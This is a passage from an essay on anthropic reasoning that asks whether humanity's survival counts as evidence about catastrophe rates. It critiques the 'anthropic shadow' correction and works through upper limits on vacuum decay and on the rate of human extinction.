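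Denying that the two are equally probable at every rate would mean that someone who already knows Earth survived should think the danger greater on learning that he lives there, and it is hard to see why he should. Nor can Jack say that he knew of Earth's survival without evidence, because before he looked at the evidence, he might have been Jill. This argument, like Neal's with paired observers, relies on the principle that people who pool their evidence should be able to agree.

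Thomas's full conclusion also requires that Jill be right to treat Earth's history as she would treat a run of coin tosses. This premise is less secure, and some followers of SSA will object to it because the number of people who ever live depends on what happened to Earth. But their objection is about how to count observers, and it applies to Jill as much as to Jack. It doesn't support the idea that survival is uninformative because Jack could not have seen the alternative.

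Armstrong gets a similar result without a second planet. In this example, you cross a wood by one of two roads, and there is an even chance that somebody has tampered with one of them, picked at random. You take road A at eight o'clock and come out safely at noon. If somebody had tampered with road A, you would have come across the tampering at ten. The tampering is a deadly booby trap in one version of the story, a roadblock in another and a coat of fluorescent pink paint in a third.

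In the paint case, the probability before you set out was 1/2 that both roads were clean, 1/4 that road A was pink and 1/4 that road B was. Seeing no paint on road A rules out the second possibility, so the probability that someone has painted a road falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The answer is the same for the roadblock. For the booby trap, anyone who takes survival as given must leave the probability that someone has trapped a road at 1/2, because you would not have survived a trap on road A.

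Armstrong replies that the trap need not kill instantly. Suppose the unlucky version of you has a moment at ten o'clock to see what is happening. You are then alive and informed on either road, so you should update exactly as you would for paint. Nothing between ten and noon gives you a reason to reverse the update. This assumes that stories which give you the same information at ten should be treated the same way, whatever happens to the unlucky version afterwards. Rejecting that assumption has the odd result that your estimate of the danger would change if an investigator showed, ten years later, that a walker could have spotted the trap from the previous bend. Your estimate might even depend on how long a brain keeps working in an explosion.

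The Cuban missile crisis is a real case with the same structure. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov blocked the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine, which probably averted a nuclear war. If he had failed, some people would still have been alive the next day and known that the war had begun. For them, finding no war on 28 October was ordinary evidence about how dangerous the crisis had been.

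Many people alive today were born after 1962, but they can talk to people who witnessed that year's events. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior must reach the same conclusion if their conclusions are common knowledge between them. If the younger person starts from a different prior, they can ask what the witness would have concluded from that prior. Either way, if a witness should count the peaceful outcome of 1962 as evidence, someone born in 1990 should too.

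Armstrong extends the chain back through the generations, but this works only as far back as there were people who could have reasoned about the danger. For earlier times he substitutes a machine that might have orbited the Earth and recorded what happened. This step is weaker, because an imaginary machine cannot pass any evidence on to us. The examples of the Martian and the fertilised egg support the argument better for dangers that old. The theorem also assumes that both people are certain who they are, so the argument does not cover worlds with exact copies of us.

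### Choices that depend on the update

A belief about danger should also help people stay alive. Suppose you pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You point the gun at your head, pull the trigger and survive. You must now play a second round, with the same gun or the other one.

Ordinary updating gives odds of 999 to 1 that you are holding the safer gun, so you keep it. Someone who thinks her survival is not evidence still regards the two guns as equally dangerous and would switch for a penny. Before the first round, a player who plans to keep her gun has about a 1 in 2 chance of living through both rounds, because she will almost certainly survive if she picked the safer gun and die if she didn't. A player who plans to switch must face the dangerous gun once, so her chance is about 1 in 1,000. For those who survive the first round,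 the chance of surviving the second is about 99.8% with the same gun and 0.2% with the other. An outsider would bet on the player who keeps her gun.

The argument assumes that a way of forming beliefs is faulty if acting on those beliefs predictably gets people killed. One objection is that the argument relies too much on intuition, which is often wrong about probability. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, most people fail to see that they should switch doors. Some people also don't find it strange that the survivor has learned nothing. They think her probabilities should cover only what she could observe, as they would if someone had run the game many times and shown her only a run in which she lived.

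This objection fails. Comparing the survival chances requires no intuition about what the survivor has learned, and any outsider who counted the deaths would get the same result. The story about repeated runs also changes the set-up by discarding the runs that end in death, whereas the original had one player who pulled the trigger once. The most serious problem is that nobody can apply the rule consistently. If the survivor's probabilities cover only outcomes she lives to see, her chance of dying in the next round is zero, and she has no reason to prefer either gun or to refuse to play. If she allows for her death when she chooses but not when she learns from evidence, her two sets of probabilities contradict each other.

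How much an assessor learns from survival still depends on what she knew beforehand. Dynomight describes a dinner party at which guests must play a round with a revolver. In one version, a guest who survives learns that her revolver is empty. In another, all the revolvers have bullets in half of their chambers, and she learns nothing about hers because she already knew how it was loaded. Death was possible in both versions, and she would learn just as much in each if the guests fired into the ground and went home when a gun went off. The difference comes from how unsure she was about her revolver. This may explain part of the appeal of the "no" answer. Someone who thinks of the catastrophe rate as a fixed, known number will rightly think that survival can't change it, but an assessor wants an estimate because she doesn't know the rate.

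A more general argument holds that anyone who ignores survival will reject their own rule on reflection. It concerns the plan you would make for yourself before the danger arrives. Suppose that wherever you would have died, you instead become a ghost that perceives nothing and can do nothing. The ghost has no effect on the world, and you value what happens there just as you did before, so the best plan is the same with or without ghosts. But with ghosts you exist in every outcome, so you have no reason to depart from ordinary updating. The best plan must therefore use ordinary updating without ghosts too.

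We can measure the effect of the mistake with a coin game. The coin has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. It is equally likely to be fair or to land on 0 every time, and if it ever lands on 1, you die. Before each toss, you state your probability p that it will land on 1. Whether or not you survive the toss, a friend then receives 1000 × (1 − (p − x)²) points, where x is the number that comes up, so your friend does best on average if your probabilities are accurate.

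At the start, the probability of a 1 is 1/4. Suppose seven tosses in a row come up 0. A player who thinks she has learned nothing still answers 1/4. But a fair coin gives seven 0s only once in 128 tries, so the odds are now 128 to 1 that the coin is harmless, and the probability of a 1 on the next toss is 1/258. If you work out in advance which answer would earn your friend the most after seven 0s, you also get 1/258. Planning to answer 1/4 instead loses about 30 points on average on that toss alone. A player who cared only about points scored while she was alive would answer 0 every time, not 1/4, because only tosses that come up 0 would count for her.

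The argument works for dangers that arise during your own life, because you were there beforehand to make the plan. Someone born in 1990 could not have planned before the Cuban missile crisis how to interpret it, so ignoring its outcome is not strictly inconsistent on this test, though it would be strange if the rules of evidence changed when a person is born. For the same reason, the argument does not refute the doomsday argument, which concerns when in history a person comes to exist.

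Another defence of the "no" answer accepts that death is not special. It concerns "deadly games", which end just when the player would have learned that the odds were against her. In one such game, a revolver has six chambers, and between one and five of them hold bullets. On each turn the player spins the cylinder and fires at an antique vase. An empty chamber earns her a reward, while a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. She may stop before any turn and take the vase home. Given that she is still playing, the probability that she has seen only empty chambers is 1 however many bullets there are, so supposedly she has learned nothing. Even if she had, she could not use the lesson, because every turn offers the same choice. If she was right to start, she is right to continue, and if she was wrong, she finds out only when the vase breaks.

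The first half of this defence repeats the mistake of taking her presence in the game as given, when she is more likely to be there if there are fewer bullets. The second half shows at most that the update doesn't change what she does, and she can still be right to feel more confident after a hundred empty chambers than she did at the start.

In other games the update does change what she should do. Suppose the revolver holds either one bullet or five, with equal probability, each empty chamber pays $100 and the vase is worth $300. Playing until the vase breaks earns $500 on average with one bullet and $20 with five. The game is therefore worth $260 beforehand, so she should take the vase. But suppose someone forces her to play one round, and the chamber is empty. One bullet is now five times as likely as five, and playing on is worth $420. If she ignores her survival, she will still value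 the game at $260 and give up an average of $120 by taking the vase. She will also tend to stop too early if someone may be secretly adding bullets between rounds, because she will expect more bullets than she should. People today are in a similar position to the player forced to play the first round, because earlier generations ran the risks of the Cold War and people now have to decide how to deal with the risks that come next.

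The defence is right that survival is poor at warning us of danger. Safe years can lower an estimate of the risk from a catastrophe that would kill everyone but never raise it, and the one event that would show the estimate to be far too low would leave nobody to correct it. If a society starts out too confident, its survival will only make it more confident. Any warning has to come from other evidence, such as disasters the society has lived through.

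## Estimating rates of catastrophes that usually leave survivors

People can count the disasters they survive. An eruption that kills nine people in ten still leaves an ash layer and people who can date it. Each eruption an assessor finds can raise her estimate of the rate, while safe years never do. But some eruptions of the same kind might have killed everyone, and no record could include those. If she finds four eruptions in the last hundred periods, she has to decide whether to estimate the rate at about 4% per period or higher, to allow for such eruptions.

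### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

The case for a higher figure rests largely on the Toba example, in which P, the chance of an eruption in a given million years, is 0.5 and Q, the chance that humanity survives it, is 0.1. Ćirković and colleagues work out how probable it is that the eruption happened in the last million years, given that we are here now. We could be here because there was no eruption, which has a probability of 0.5, or because there was one and we survived it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The second possibility accounts for 0.05 out of 0.55, or 1/11. In symbols, the probability is

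PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The rate of 0.5 is 5.5 times this figure. They call this ratio an "overconfidence parameter" and conclude that an eruption is actually 5.5 times as probable as we initially estimated. Ćirković had already used the example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, where he took the 5.5 to indicate a gross error in risk estimates.

The arithmetic is correct, but it predicts what survivors will find when the rate is already known. If the rate is 0.5, survivors will find on average one eruption for every eleven periods in their past. The assessor has to infer an unknown rate from a known record, so she must compare 0.5 with the other rates that could have produced the same record.

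Suppose there are a million planets where the rate is 1/2 per period and another million where it is 1/11, with a lethality of 0.9 on all of them. After eleven periods, the expected numbers are:

| | Rate of 1/2 | Rate of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets that still have observers | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| Planets that still have observers and have had exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

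Survivors on the planets with the higher rate find too few eruptions, averaging one in eleven periods, as the formula predicts. But an assessor whose own record shows one eruption in eleven periods is about 72 times as likely to live on a planet where the true rate is 1/11 as on one with the higher rate. Multiplying her observed frequency by 5.5 would give her the rate on the planets where she almost certainly doesn't live. The odds are the same if there is only one planet and she starts by thinking the two rates equally probable, because the likelihoods are in the same ratio.

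### Two effects that cancel

Thomas explains this result with three claims. The first is that long survival is evidence of a low rate. In the table, survival favours 1/11 over 1/2 by 391,035 to 1,393, or about 281 to 1. He then grants that, given survival, the recorded frequency is evidence for a rate higher than itself. About 39% of the surviving planets with the higher rate have had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of those with the lower rate, most of which have had none. The single eruption therefore favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. Finally, he claims that the two effects cancel and leave a rate close to the observed frequency. Dividing 281 by 3.9 shows that the combined evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. One head in eleven tosses of a coin favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same ratio.

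Thomas reads Ćirković and colleagues as concentrating on the second effect and neglecting the first, though he finds their exact position hard to make out. He compares the mistake to base-rate neglect in medicine. Suppose a test misses 1% of cases of a disease and never gives a false alarm, and a patient tests negative. This is strong evidence that she is healthy, but if the odds were 999 to 1 beforehand that she had the disease, they are still about 10 to 1 afterwards.

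The correction still fails with a longer record. With ten eruptions in 110 periods, the second effect alone would favour the higher rate by more than 800,000 to 1. But surviving all 110 periods is such strong evidence for the lower rate that the combined evidence favours it by more than a billion billion to 1.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached the same conclusion by taking death out of the story. On an imaginary planet, each catastrophe has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green, and nobody ever goes extinct. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants could reason that planets with blue skies have, on average, had fewer catastrophes than their rates would suggest, that theirs is such a planet, and that they should therefore revise their estimate upwards. This would be a mistake. The probability of n catastrophes and a blue sky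 is

P(n and blue | rate) = P(n | rate) × P(blue | n).

The last factor depends on the number of catastrophes but not on their rate, so it cancels when the inhabitants compare rates. They can therefore ignore the sky and estimate the rate from the number of catastrophes.

Extinction works in the same way, because the rate affects survival only through the catastrophes that actually happen. An assessor who has already counted them gets no further evidence about the rate from survival. Thomas illustrates this with a dog that sometimes barks when its owner's coin lands heads. An owner who has watched every toss learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

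Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that people can see a green sky but cannot see their own extinction. Crisford debated this with the blogger who wrote *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on Cold Button Issues. The blogger imagined an assassin who kills everybody about to get more heads than average from a coin, and argued that any survivor would surely know that their estimate of how often the coin lands heads was biased. Crisford later granted that people cannot observe their own extinction, but could not see why this difference should change the answer.

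The assassin doesn't change the answer either. Suppose he kills anyone who gets more than five heads in ten tosses, and you survive with four. If the coin is fair, survivors will see fewer than five heads on average. But a person with four heads survives whatever the coin's bias, so your evidence about the coin is four heads in ten. A group's average record can be too low even when a member who knows her own record has no reason to adjust it.

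All this assumes that we know of every eruption. Suppose erosion destroys the traces of half of all eruptions, so that four known eruptions in a hundred periods suggest a rate of 8%. Survival then affects the estimate, because every hidden eruption would have been another chance of extinction. If the lethality is 0.5, the rate with the highest likelihood falls from 8% to about 5.3%. The general formula is f / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − b)), where f is the observed frequency, d is the share of eruptions that leave lasting traces and b is the lethality. Ćirković and colleagues hold that the anthropic shadow adds to the losses from erosion, but in this model survival partly offsets the correction for erosion.

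### Estimating the rate and the lethality together

An assessor seldom knows the lethality, so she has to estimate it along with the rate. Let a be the rate, expressed as a chance per period, and b the lethality. She divides the past into N periods, each short enough to contain at most one catastrophe, and counts k catastrophes, all of which left survivors. A quiet period has a probability of 1 − a, and a period with a survived catastrophe has a probability of a(1 − b). The likelihood of the whole record is therefore

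aᵏ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ (1 − b)ᵏ.

Ćirković and colleagues give the same expression, multiplied by the number of orders in which the catastrophes could have come. That number is the same for all values of a and b, so it cancels. The first two factors involve only the rate and are the same as those for k heads in N tosses of a coin. The last factor involves only the lethality. Ćirković and colleagues present the formula as a generalisation of the Toba example, but it contains no correction to the rate.

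If her priors for the rate and the lethality are independent, she can estimate the two separately. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior for each, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. After she updates on k catastrophes in N periods, the average rate is (k + 1)/(N + 2) and the average lethality is 1/(k + 2). With four catastrophes in a hundred periods, the rate is 5/102, or about 4.9%, and the lethality is 1/6. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 0.8% that the next period brings a catastrophe that kills everyone.

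The estimated rate is slightly above the observed 4% because the uniform prior has a mean of 50%, and a hundred periods of evidence don't fully remove its influence. This isn't an effect of the anthropic shadow, since the same would happen when estimating a coin's bias from four heads in a hundred tosses.

The 2010 paper contains a misprint that affects these figures. To turn the likelihood into probabilities, the assessor must divide it by its total over all values of a and b. With uniform priors, and with the number of possible orders included, that total is 1/((1 + k)(1 + N)). The paper derives this total correctly but then multiplies by it instead of dividing. For four catastrophes in a hundred periods, the printed formula therefore adds up to 1/255,025 instead of 1. The mistake doesn't affect the relative support for different values, so the curve has the right shape, but probabilities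 can't be read directly off it.

Four survived catastrophes are much weaker evidence about lethality than a hundred periods are about the rate. Under the uniform prior, there is still a 5% chance that the lethality is above 0.45. If she had started with a prior proportional to (1 − b)⁸, which has an average lethality of 1/10, her average after seeing the record would be 1/14. The chance of a fatal catastrophe in the next period would fall from about 0.8% to 0.35%, even though the record and her estimate of the rate would be the same.

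She can estimate lethality better by looking at what each catastrophe did. The formula counts every survived eruption the same, whether it wiped out a few villages or killed nearly everyone. By one contested estimate, which Ćirković and colleagues cite, Toba reduced humanity to about a thousand people. If that is right, it suggests a higher lethality than survival alone does. Lethality may also have changed since then, because a worldwide population with farms and stored food faces different dangers from a small population of foragers. These differences don't affect the estimate of the rate, because if each past eruption had its own lethality, the last factor would become a product of separate chances of survival, which still would not contain the rate.

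When the record contains no catastrophes, k is zero and the last factor is 1 for every lethality. The assessor learns that the rate is probably low, but her estimate of the lethality doesn't change. Ćirković and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their model.

That holds only if her priors for the rate and the lethality are independent. Suppose she thinks a hazard is equally likely to be frequent and mild, with a rate of 10% and a lethality of 0.1, or rare and deadly, with a rate of 1% and a lethality of 0.9. She then learns that there have been no events in a hundred periods. This is almost 14,000 times as probable if the hazard is rare, so her estimate of the lethality rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.9, even though she has no events to study. Brewer and colleagues find this pattern throughout the study of life's abundance in the universe, where data often support conclusions about quantities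 that don't appear in the likelihood. Large eruptions and impacts are generally rarer than small ones, so an assessor of natural hazards should expect the same pattern.

### The largest correction the shadow could justify

Some assessors will still refuse to count survival as evidence, despite the arguments against this. Others may reach the same result using SSA if they assume a very large number of inhabited planets and a time-indexed reference class. Crisford could make sense of the anthropic shadow only under those two assumptions.

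Crisford accepts the first assumption but finds the second arbitrary, because it is unclear what "the same stage" of a planet's history would mean for aliens. It could be 4.5 billion years into the planet's history, 3.7 billion years into the history of life or 100,000 years into the history of language. He also points out that Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had proposed that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they hold for a range of reference classes. Bostrom faulted the doomsday argument for failing that test, which the shadow also fails.

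Even so, an assessor can work out how much this view would change her estimate. Jonas Moss wrote down the necessary likelihood in a reply to Crisford, though he later withdrew the argument he had based on it. To give survival no weight, she divides the likelihood of her record by the chance of surviving all N periods, which is (1 − ab)ᴺ. The result simplifies to

pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where p = aQ / (1 − a + aQ).

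Here Q is 1 − b, the chance of surviving a catastrophe, and p is the frequency that survivors expect to find, which was 1/11 in the Toba example. The likelihood is highest when p equals the observed frequency f. Solving for the rate gives

a = f / (Q + (1 − Q)f).

Thomas derives the same formula. The second term in the denominator is never negative, so the best-supported rate is never more than f/Q. Even an assessor who gives survival no weight at all can therefore raise the observed frequency by a factor of at most 1/Q. For an observed frequency of 5%, the results are:

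| Lethality | Chance of survival, Q | Largest possible factor, 1/Q | Best-supported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 5.05% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 34.5% |

If nine catastrophes in ten leave survivors, the two sides of the dispute over the anthropic shadow give estimates of 5% and 5.5%. Adding one eruption to a list of five would change the estimate more. The same formula converts any upper limit read off the likelihood curve, so a limit of 9% would become 9.9%. The overconfidence parameter has the same ceiling of 1/Q, which it approaches when the catastrophe is rare. The Toba example showed such a large effect because it assumed that nine eruptions in ten would kill everyone.

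An assessor who takes this view also has to estimate the lethality, Q, from evidence other than the count, because the likelihood depends only on p, and many combinations of rate and lethality give the same p. Four catastrophes in a hundred periods fit a rate of 4% and a lethality of zero as well as they fit a rate of 29% and a lethality of 0.9. If she treats humanity's survival as evidence, the second combination fits far worse, partly because it gives humanity only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving four catastrophes.

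A high Q also makes the anthropic shadow an unlikely explanation for a clean record. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Jessica Taylor, 2023) relays Michael Vassar's remark that a nuclear war would probably leave people who could rebuild, so if nuclear wars were common, we should expect to find traces of earlier ones. The formula for p supports this. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in each period and a 90% chance of leaving survivors. After ten periods, only about one surviving planet in 600 would have a clean record. If the catastrophe always left survivors, the figure would be one in 1,024.

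SIA, FNC and ordinary updating all use the full count without a correction, because every history that fits the record has the same past. SSA with a reference class that includes future people can still give a different answer, since a higher rate implies a shorter future. Crisford describes the result as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument. The 1/Q limit doesn't cover this effect, but the effect is also modest in a simple model of a rarely lethal hazard. Suppose Earth is the only inhabited planet, each period has the same number of people, and humanity can die out only from this hazard, which has a lethality of 0.1. After five catastrophes in a hundred periods, the record favours a 5% rate over a 10% rate by about 5.3 to 1 under the other principles and about 4.1 to 1 under SSA with everyone in the reference class.

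An assessor who is unsure of Q can set an upper limit on the correction by using the lowest value she considers credible. This works well for hazards that most people would survive, but the limit rises quickly for deadlier ones. If Q is 0.01, the rate can be up to a hundred times the observed frequency. If Q is zero, the rate has no upper limit, and the observed frequency is also zero because nobody can have lived through such an event.

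## Setting upper limits on catastrophes that leave no survivors

For a catastrophe that always kills everyone, the observed frequency of zero is a poor estimate of the rate, because even a serious danger leaves some years safe. An assessor can still calculate an upper limit, the highest rate that her evidence does not count heavily against.

If she counts survival as evidence, she can calculate an upper limit on the catastrophe's rate from the number of years survived. At a constant rate of μ per year, the chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is e^(−μt). This is the likelihood of μ, and it falls towards zero as μ rises. To set the limit, she chooses a likelihood that she considers too low to take seriously and solves for μ. A likelihood of 5% gives a limit of 3/t, 1% gives 4.6/t, and one in a million gives 13.8/t. After a thousand safe years, the limit at the 5% level is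 therefore 3 per thousand years.

If an analyst takes survival for granted, the likelihood of survival is 1 at every catastrophe rate, so she can't use it to set an upper limit on the rate. She needs another fact whose probability depends on the rate even among survivors.

### Vacuum decay and cosmic rays

The clearest case is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a small region could drop to a lower state. The change would spread at almost the speed of light, altering the particles that make up all known life. In the 1980s, physicists asked whether a particle accelerator could set this off.

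In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut summarises an argument that he and Martin Rees made in 1983. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, sometimes collide with each other at about 100 million times the energy that accelerators reached when he wrote. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 such collisions had happened within our past light cone, the region from which a bubble of new vacuum could have reached us by now. None destroyed us, so they concluded that accelerators were safe. Hut extended the argument to collisions between heavy ions in 1984, and a 2000 safety report for Brookhaven National Laboratory, which was about to open a heavy-ion collider, cited both results.

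The argument has two parts. The first compares natural collisions with man-made ones and concludes that accelerators add little to whatever danger exists, because nature produces many more of these collisions than people do. Ćirković and colleagues accept this part, noting that even a tenfold increase would be trivial if the natural risk were 10⁻⁵⁰ per year. The second part infers from our survival that the natural risk is small. They reject this inference and find the same mistake in the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. Without it, the comparison shows only that accelerators would cause a small share of an unknown risk.

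The objection fails if our survival is evidence, but physicists who rely on survival seldom defend treating it that way. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 physicists, most of whom had published on the subject. Their average probability that our vacuum could decay at all was 45.6%, with answers ranging from about zero to 95%. Eleven saw no chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay, and four of those eleven argued that if it were possible, it would have happened already. They pointed to the extreme heat of the early universe and to the billions of years in which natural processes could have triggered decay. Both points rely on our survival, as Hut and Rees's argument does.

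### Why Earth's late formation is informative

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to set an upper limit on the catastrophe rate without treating survival as evidence.

Suppose equal numbers of habitable planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and observers take equally long to evolve on both. The later planets have to escape destruction for an extra 4 billion years before observers appear. If a typical region of space suffers a sterilising catastrophe once per billion years, only about 1.8% of regions survive those extra years, so early planets will have about 55 times as many observers as late ones. If the catastrophe comes once per 10 billion years, early planets will have only about 1.5 times as many. All these observers have survived, but those on late planets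 have evidence against the higher rate.

The full model allows for every possible formation date. Let τ be the average time between catastrophes in a region, so that the rate is 1/τ. A planet that forms at time x and takes a further time y to produce observers must escape destruction for x + y, which has a probability of

e^(−(x + y)/τ) = e^(−x/τ) × e^(−y/τ).

The last factor is the same for early and late planets, so it drops out when we compare them. The share of observers on planets that formed at time x is therefore proportional to the number of planets that formed then, multiplied by e^(−x/τ). We don't need to know how long observers usually take to evolve, as long as we assume that this time doesn't depend on when the planet formed.

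Tegmark and Bostrom took the number of planets from simulations that allowed for the slow build-up of heavy elements and for damage from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They then calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as Earth or later. This chance falls to 5% if the average time between catastrophes, τ, is 2.5 billion years, and to 0.1% if τ is 1.1 billion years. They therefore concluded with 95% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most once every 2.5 billion years on average, and with 99.9% confidence that the limit is about once every billion years. So even someone who gives survival no weight as evidence can reject the claim that typical regions are sterilised every thousand years.

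*Are you confident about that?* (Ball, 2005) misreported Tegmark and Bostrom's result as a 99.9% probability that a habitable planet is sterilised every 1.1 billion years. The 1.1 billion years is a lower limit on the time between catastrophes, and the evidence is compatible with their never happening. Tegmark and Bostrom's own conclusion, that life on Earth is highly unlikely to be annihilated in the next billion years, is too strong. If τ were 2.5 billion years, which their 95% limit only just excludes, the chance would be about one in three. The limit is more reassuring over shorter periods. Even at one catastrophe per 1.1 billion years, the chance in the next century would be about 1 in 11 million.

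The limit also bounds the risk from particle accelerators. The Brookhaven report estimated that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as its collider, so a natural rate below one in a billion per year means the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. The limit doesn't cover natural disasters from which life could recover, or dangers that need human technology, such as nuclear war.

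The limit depends on several modelling assumptions. Tegmark and Bostrom estimate that errors in the planet-formation model could shift the result by about 20%, and that variation in the catastrophe rate over time or between regions might amount to about 10%. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that a bubble could have started anywhere in our past light cone, whose spacetime volume grows as the fourth power of the universe's age for most of cosmic history. The danger at any one place therefore increases with time, which makes late planets even less likely to have observers. Their simplified calculation leaves this out, so their limit is weaker than it could be. A more serious problem would arise if observers evolved more slowly on early planets than on late ones. Earth's late formation would then be less surprising at high catastrophe rates, and the limit would be too strict.

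### Does the limit need a reference class?

Ball thought the calculation resembled the doomsday argument, and it does, because the limit treats us as a random draw from observers on planets that formed at different times. He also recalled an earlier complaint that forecasts of this kind assign equal probabilities to events we know nothing about, but that doesn't fit this case well, because the distribution of planets comes from astrophysics.

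A draw of this kind doesn't require a theory of consciousness. As Brewer and colleagues point out, we can study one rock and draw conclusions about other rocks if we have reason to treat it as representative. They claim that the choice of reference class makes no difference, provided the class is large enough for the question. Here, the class must include observers whose planets formed much earlier or later than ours.

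A time-indexed reference class meets this requirement, because observers 4.6 billion years into their planets' histories can live on planets that formed at very different dates. So someone who assumes many inhabited planets and uses a time-indexed class to argue that survival isn't evidence must still accept Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. They could avoid this limit by narrowing the class to observers who also live 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang. Everyone in that class has escaped destruction for equally long, so the catastrophe rate doesn't affect how common each formation date is among their planets. But restricting the class by cosmic date seems even more arbitrary than restricting it by the stage of a planet's history, and nobody in this debate has defended it.

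### The limit with survival counted

Thomas thinks the planet-formation model is unnecessary. In his view, Tegmark and Bostrom leave out two pieces of evidence. The first is that observers evolved before any catastrophe, which they treat as background even though it favours low rates. The second is the full timing evidence, which is that there has been no vacuum decay here for 13.7 billion years and that observers evolved within that time.

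To include all of this, he calculates the probability of no decay in 13.7 billion years, an Earth that formed after about 9.1 billion, and observers about 4.5 billion years later. The timing of planets and observers doesn't depend on the decay rate, so those parts cancel when he compares rates. The likelihood is then e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and the 5% level gives a limit of about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other two figures in the right-hand column:

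| Confidence | Least average time between events, survival taken for granted | Least average time between events, survival counted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

Counting survival as evidence tightens the limit by a factor of slightly less than two and removes the need for a planet-formation model. As long as duplicates of the assessor are improbable, SIA, FNC and ordinary updating all support the limits in the right-hand column, and therefore also the looser limits in the left-hand column.

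Physicists can also approach the question without evidence from survival or planets. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) calculated that triggering the decay takes about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons if the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, holds at very high energies. Energetic collisions are so unlikely to produce them that they add no more danger than spontaneous decay. He concludes that cosmic-ray collisions are safe, even though vastly more of them have probably occurred near the rays' sources than earlier estimates for open space suggested. His calculation avoids the anthropic dispute, but the Standard Model is least certain at these energies, and many of the physicists who answered Stone and colleagues doubted that it could be extended so far.

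### Two hundred thousand years of *Homo sapiens*

Catastrophes that kill every human but leave other life are much more common than sterilising ones, so they need a separate limit. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this limit for all natural causes together, using the length of time our species has survived. This covers hazards that nobody has identified, which would be missed by adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards.

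The estimate assumes a constant yearly risk, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species, and takes 200,000 years as the age of *Homo sapiens*. At a rate of 6.9 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 14,000, the expected number of extinctions in that time is 13.8. The chance of having none is e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. At a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, the chance is 99.8%. Our survival therefore supports the lower rate about a million times as strongly. Any other rate far below 1 in 200,000 would give nearly the same result, because it also makes survival almost certain.

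They repeated the calculation for older starting points and less demanding levels of likelihood:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly rate with a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Yearly rate with a relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

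The longer records give tighter limits but require more confidence that much earlier humans faced dangers at least as great as ours. If the risk varied over time, each limit applies to the average risk over the period its record covers.

As Thomas notes, a relative likelihood of one in a million is not a probability of one in a million, since a strong enough prior for high rates could outweigh it. Nor is the limit an estimate. With a uniform prior on the rate, the average after 200,000 safe years is about 1 in 200,000 per year. If the assessor instead treats every factor of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100 as equally probable, the average is about 1 in 1.1 million. (Under SSA with a reference class that includes a long human future, survival also counts less strongly against high rates.)

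The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Modern travel could make a natural disease much more dangerous than it was to scattered bands of foragers. Even then, the limit has some use. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the annual chance of a natural disease ending humanity above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14. With the strictest limit in the table, that minimum rises to 870.

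### If observers take a long time to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this record might be misleading. If our species needed a long time to learn to date fossils and estimate extinction rates, anyone able to do the calculation would find a long record behind them, whatever the risk had been. To test how much this matters, they assumed that observers appear before extinction and calculated the probability of a record as long as ours under four models of how observers appear.

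The simplest model has a single chance event, such as a mutation that made language possible, which is equally likely to happen in any year. If it takes 20,000 years on average, the relative likelihood of a 1 in 14,000 extinction rate rises from 1 to 2.3 in a million. The effect has a ceiling. As the average wait grows without limit, the likelihood approaches

(1 + μt) × e^(−μt),

which is about 15 in a million for that rate. The one-in-a-million limit therefore moves only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

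The effect is small because observers who arise despite a high extinction rate usually appear early. Suppose a species lasts a thousand years on average, and the event that produces observers takes a million years on average. Few species will ever produce observers, but those that do will take only about a thousand years, so their observers will usually find a short record of survival. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high rate.

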